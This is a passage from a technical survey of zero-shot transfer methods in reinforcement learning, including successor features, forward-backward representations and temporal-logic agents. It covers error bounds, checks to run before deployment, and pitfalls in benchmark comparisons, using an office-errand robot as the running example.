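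| Boolean composition | Which of the known goals count | Transitions, step rewards, set of goals | Set operations and a lookup | Optimal if moves are deterministic | Two value functions that cover every goal |
| Forward-backward representation | Any reward on the states | Transitions | One average over reward samples | Optimal if the factorisation is exact | A long training run on varied data |
| Temporal-logic agent | Order of the steps, and in some designs what to avoid | Transitions, symbols | An automaton, then a plan over it or a network that takes it as input | Optimal with a complete set of stored policies, none for networks | Policies for every symbol, or training on many instructions |

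### Four changes to the office

For each case below, the table lists the method that needs the least new computation, assuming the agent already has everything in the last column.

Suppose coffee becomes three times as valuable as mail. If the new weights lie in the old policy's cone, keeping that policy takes the least computation of the methods with a guarantee. If they don't, GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy. A plan over subgoals doesn't help, because every subgoal is compulsory and the agent can't skip the mail when the walk is no longer worth it. The logical operators allow only two levels of reward, and an automaton without rewards records only progress. A forward-backward agent can represent the new weights, but it loses its guarantee if its model is compressed.

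If the coffee machine moves, the agent can redirect the plan's "coffee" step to the stored policy for the new cell. This completes the errand in a deterministic office where the feasibility matrix hasn't changed, and re-solving the plan also finds the shortest order. The unchanged policy walks to the old cell, and so does GPI if its feature is "collects coffee". Even with one feature per cell, GPI needs a stored policy that goes near the new cell. Boolean composition has no slice for the new cell if it was never a goal. A forward-backward agent only has to look up B for the new cell, but it may have learned little about how to get there. A temporal-logic agent keeps its automaton but, like the plan, needs a stored policy for the new cell.

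If the mail must now come before the coffee, the old plan breaks the new rule. The least demanding method with a guarantee is a temporal-logic agent that composes a skill for each step, which completes the instruction if the agent can make every transition from every state. To find the shortest route, it must also take distances into account, either with a complete set of stored policies or, in a deterministic office, by re-solving the plan over subgoals. GPI, Boolean composition and forward-backward agents fail unless the designer added a record of completed steps to the state before training.

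A blocked passage changes the transition probabilities, which every row of the table lists as fixed. If the old policy was optimal and never uses the passage from its usual start, it is still optimal from there, because its return is the same and the blockage can only remove alternatives. This assumes that the obstacle doesn't add a useful move, such as waiting in place by pushing against it. If the old policy does use the passage, no method in the table has a guarantee until the agent recomputes the affected policies, because its stored results were computed with the passage open.

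*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a more drastic version of this change, using a nine-by-nine grid whose cells can be rearranged so that any two become neighbours. It compared behavioural foundation models with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many environments and rewards so that it learns to adapt from its own experience. Both kinds of agent had six episodes to adapt. The foundation models handled new rewards in a single layout but failed when the training data mixed several layouts. The meta-learning agents handled new layouts and new rewards, but only after training on a wide variety of both.

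The foundation models failed because nothing in their input identified the current layout, so they learned a compromise between layouts. Grigsby and colleagues added a network that infers the dynamics from the agent's recent steps. On a simulated humanoid that copies recorded movements, a model trained under varied wind and gravity had a joint-position error of 132.7, and the extra network reduced it to 121.5. A model trained without this variation had an error of 117.2 in familiar conditions and 194.7 in unfamiliar ones. The model with the extra network had an error of 145.9 in the unfamiliar conditions.

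### Three sources of error

Learned methods rarely meet the exact conditions in the table. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore bound the loss by a sum of three terms:

loss ≤ C₁ · (inference error) + C₂ · (reward error) + C₃ · (approximation error).

Inference error arises when the method for deriving a policy from the stored representation is inexact, so it would remain even if learning were perfect. Reward error arises when the agent's encoding of the reward differs from the true reward. Approximation error is the error in the networks' outputs caused by limited data, network size or training.

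| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | No stored policy suits the new weights | The reward isn't a weighted sum of the features | Wrong successor features for a stored policy |
| Universal successor features | None | The same | Wrong successor features for the new weights |
| Forward-backward representation | Visits don't factorise exactly in d dimensions | None listed separately | Wrong F or B |
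| Direct methods (Hilbert representations, functional reward encoding) | None | The vector z stands for a different reward | Wrong value function |

For GPI, the bound is

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · ( φ_max · min ‖w − w_i‖ + δ + ‖w‖ · η ),

where δ is the largest reward misfit on any step and η is the largest error in the stored successor features. With γ = 0.9 and with features and weights of length 1, an error of 0.05 in any of the three places adds 1 to the bound. (The appendix by Di Ventura and colleagues leaves the factor 2/(1 − γ) out of the last term. But an agent can act on the same wrong estimate at every step, so the term needs it.)

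The method whose bound has the fewest terms isn't necessarily the best choice. The terms have different units, such as distances between weights for GPI and errors in predicted visits for forward-backward models. An empty cell may only mean that the error is counted under another term. For example, the bound for a forward-backward model has no term for reward error, but the model's failure to factorise visits blurs rewards in much the same way. The bound for direct methods has a smaller constant, but it limits the error in the predicted value, whereas the others limit the return that the agent loses. Acting on a wrong prediction can cause a loss of up to 2/(1 − γ) times the prediction error. All the bounds can also be very loose. In the corridor, GPI had a bound of 22.4 and a loss of zero.

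Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a tighter bound on the damage from a misfitted reward:

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞.

Here Δr is the misfit, and ΔM is the difference in expected visits between the optimal policy for the fitted reward and the optimal policy for the true reward. The first policy collects at least as much of the fitted reward as the second, so it can earn less true reward only because of the misfit in states that the two visit differently. Suppose the fitted reward in the corridor misses a reward of 1.5 in cell 6. Starting from cell 2, the walk left has 1.9 discounted visits and the walk right has 3.439, with no cells in common, so the bound is 5.339 × 1.5 = 8.0. The general bound was 30, and the true loss is 0.194. Calculating ΔM requires the optimal policy for the true reward, so the bound is more useful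 for explaining failures than for predicting them.

For forward-backward models, the inference term can be large. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A 20-by-20 grid with four actions would need 1,600, far more than the 50 to 100 used in many experiments. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal Q-values has no upper limit across all rewards. A wrong Q-value doesn't always change the best action, as in the example with three doors, but the chosen action is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

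Approximation error may matter more in practice. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) makes later features of the reward depend on earlier ones. If the first features place the reward in one corner of a room, the next can describe that corner in detail. In theory, the model can then represent a much wider range of rewards. The method raised scores by about 15% on a robot arm that had to reach precise positions, but did little for most locomotion tasks. Cetin and colleagues suspect that limited exploration in the training data or the simplicity of the environments mattered more in those tasks.

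The results for plans and Boolean composition have conditions but no error terms for estimating the loss when those conditions fail. If the distances between subgoals change unequally, the theorem on plans no longer guarantees that the old order is best, and the designer has to compute separately how much longer it takes. For Boolean composition, the loss depends on both the amount of randomness and whether chance can end the episode at the wrong goal.

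### Tests before use

A designer should first write down what changed: the locations, the weights, the features, the order or the transitions. The type of change determines which row of the table applies.

The next step is to recompute reachability. If the map is known, a search from the start and from each subgoal gives the new feasibility matrix and shows any ledge that would trap the agent. Without a map, the designer can count how many recorded steps lie near the new goal and repeat a sample of old steps in the current environment. If the outcomes differ from the record, the transitions have changed and the stored predictions may be wrong.

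If the agent estimates the reward from samples, the designer should measure the regression error on states that weren't used to fit it. The average error can be low even when the estimate is useless. If one state in 10,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, a model that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.0001. Comparing this with the error of a constant prediction shows that the model has learned nothing. The designer should also check the error on the highest-reward states separately, since those are usually the ones the agent has to find.

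Tu and colleagues found that least squares often fails in this way because there are so many low-reward states. Their method starts from the least-squares estimate and widens the gap between the rewards predicted for high-reward and low-reward states, while staying close to the original fit. It improved performance on 18 of 20 locomotion tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. With a forward-backward model, it raised the success rate in one maze task from 77.5% to 88.8% but lowered it in another from 51.5% to 45.7%, so even a reward estimate that ranks states better still needs to be tested before use.

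The model itself can also be checked with little computation. Rescaling the reward, or adding a constant to it in an endless task, shouldn't change the best actions. Zheng and colleagues used this property to test a forward-backward model in an environment with only three states and three actions. After 100,000 training steps, the model still had small but persistent errors in this test and in its predicted visits.

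The designer can then run the advantage test on the old policy under the new reward. If the policy fails, a new method has to achieve a higher value than the old policy does under that reward.

Finally, the designer should run trials comparing the chosen method with the old policy, a random policy and a policy retrained for the new task. The table gives the expected returns of these three policies from cell 2 of the corridor, where the old policy is "always left".

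| Change | Random policy | Old policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1.5 added on the right | 0.646 | 0.9 | 1.094 |
| Reward of 1 moved from cell 0 to cell 6 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.729 |

In the first row, a method that scores 0.9 does much better than random but no better than the old policy. In the second row, the old policy is worse than random, so a method that scores 0.2 could beat both and still collect barely a quarter of the available return.

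It makes sense to retrain for only a few validation tasks before deployment, since retraining for every new task would defeat the purpose of transfer. Cetin and colleagues recommend training several versions of a model and comparing them on such tasks, because the best training method depends on the data. In their experiments, favouring recorded actions with high estimated value was essential on data from purposeful behaviour but hurt performance on data from random exploration.

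A robot that breaks nothing in 100 independent trials could still have a failure rate of about 3%. Random policies and old policies with a new reward may be dangerous on a real robot, so comparisons with them should be run in a simulator.

### How a good score can mislead

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* that behavioral foundation models produce near-optimal policies only for rewards in the span of their features. If every test reward is a weighted sum of those features, the reward error is zero by construction, so the test can't show how well a model handles rewards outside that span.

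The training data can favour the test tasks too. Cetin and colleagues pooled the experience of agents that had learned a few standard tasks, then tested new models separately on those tasks and on others. Successor features based on the data-collecting behaviour did well on the original tasks but fell behind forward-backward models on the others.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish test settings within the training range, settings that combine familiar values in new ways, and settings outside the range. With rewards, a new combination of values may not be a new task. Suppose an agent trained on tasks where coffee was worth between 1 and 3 and mail was worth 1, and on tasks where mail was worth between 1 and 3 and coffee was worth 1. A test with both worth 3 counts as a new combination, but it is the same task as both worth 1, because only the ratio matters. A test with coffee worth 5 and mail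 worth 1 is a new task.

Measuring how much performance a method loses requires a retrained policy for comparison. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* includes an agent trained separately on each task from the same data. Cetin and colleagues compare their general agent with published results for single-task agents on nine locomotion datasets. Their agent's scores total 719.5, between two strong single-task methods at 692.6 and 752.9. This is impressive for an agent trained without rewards, but each dataset mostly records attempts at the task being tested, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Matching a retrained agent also means little if that agent performs poorly, as single-task agents did on randomly explored humanoid data.

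Search at test time can account for most of a score. *ABI* reports that a weak imitation policy averaged 58.4 on a set of simulated control tasks. The same policy averaged 655.2 when a stored value estimate guided its choice of actions, close to the 661.2 of the best zero-shot agent in the comparison. A reader who saw only the final score might credit the policy rather than the search. Di Ventura and colleagues suggest giving all methods the same amount of search.

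Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its agents every 10,000 training steps and reports the highest score for each simulated body. Finding the step with the highest score requires the test rewards, which a designer doesn't have before the new task arrives.

An average can hide complete failures, so someone choosing a method should see its score on the task they need. In the comparison on nine datasets, the standard forward-backward agent averaged about 22, but it scored 91.7 on one dataset and less than 2 on four others, so the average describes almost none of them. (The paper's table lists 22.3 as this agent's total, beside totals of about 700 for other methods, but its nine scores add up to 201.3.) In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the forward-backward agent scored 75 when a robot arm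 had to reach the top right and only 4 when it had to reach the top left.

### What the usual benchmarks can and can't show

Much of the evidence on learned methods comes from URLB, a benchmark for agents that first train without a task reward, and ExORL, which provides recorded exploration data for similar simulated bodies. Di Ventura and colleagues warn that both may hide the limitations of particular representations, and call for dedicated benchmarks. The usual tasks reward movements such as walking and running, so a model can do well without distinguishing two nearby locations.

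Scores also differ between papers. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier work reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. On the walker's four tasks, the forward-backward agent averages 400 in their paper, 661 in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, and 811.5 in *ABI*, which takes its figure from an earlier paper. Differences in training may explain the gap, but the ranking of methods changes too. ICVF, which learns features from distances to goals, outscores the forward-backward agent by 619 to 400 in Zheng and colleagues' paper but trails it by 727.0 to 811.5 in *ABI*.

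A method's score can also differ between papers even when its code is public. Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler variant of the forward-backward method, which predicts which states the data-collecting policy will visit and improves on that policy once. It scored 379 on the walker in their tests and 128.9 when *ABI* reran it. A designer should therefore compare methods using results from the same experiment rather than from different papers.

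Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods in ten domains, using their own implementations and the same settings where possible. No method was a safe default, since their new variant had the highest average in four domains, ICVF in three and Hilbert representations in three. ICVF and Hilbert representations did best on the goal-reaching tasks with position data, and the new variant did best on those with camera images.

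Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments used to benchmark generalisation more broadly. Of these, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, but none varied the reward alone. An agent that fails in one of the 20 environments with varying rewards may have misread the scene or met an unfamiliar layout, so its score is weak evidence of how well it transfers between rewards.

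In 21 of the environments, a random seed determines at least part of each level. Kirk and colleagues argue that relying on seeds alone makes it hard to tell which kind of change an agent can handle. They recommend combining random generation, for variety, with direct control over the factors under study. To test reward transfer, the designer could generate many offices and change only the location or value of the coffee in each one.

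The direct comparisons described here also leave out re-pointed plans, Boolean composition and temporal-logic agents. Anyone choosing between one of these and a forward-backward model will have to run both on the same tasks, and count the resources used to build the library or train the model as well as the time taken after the change.
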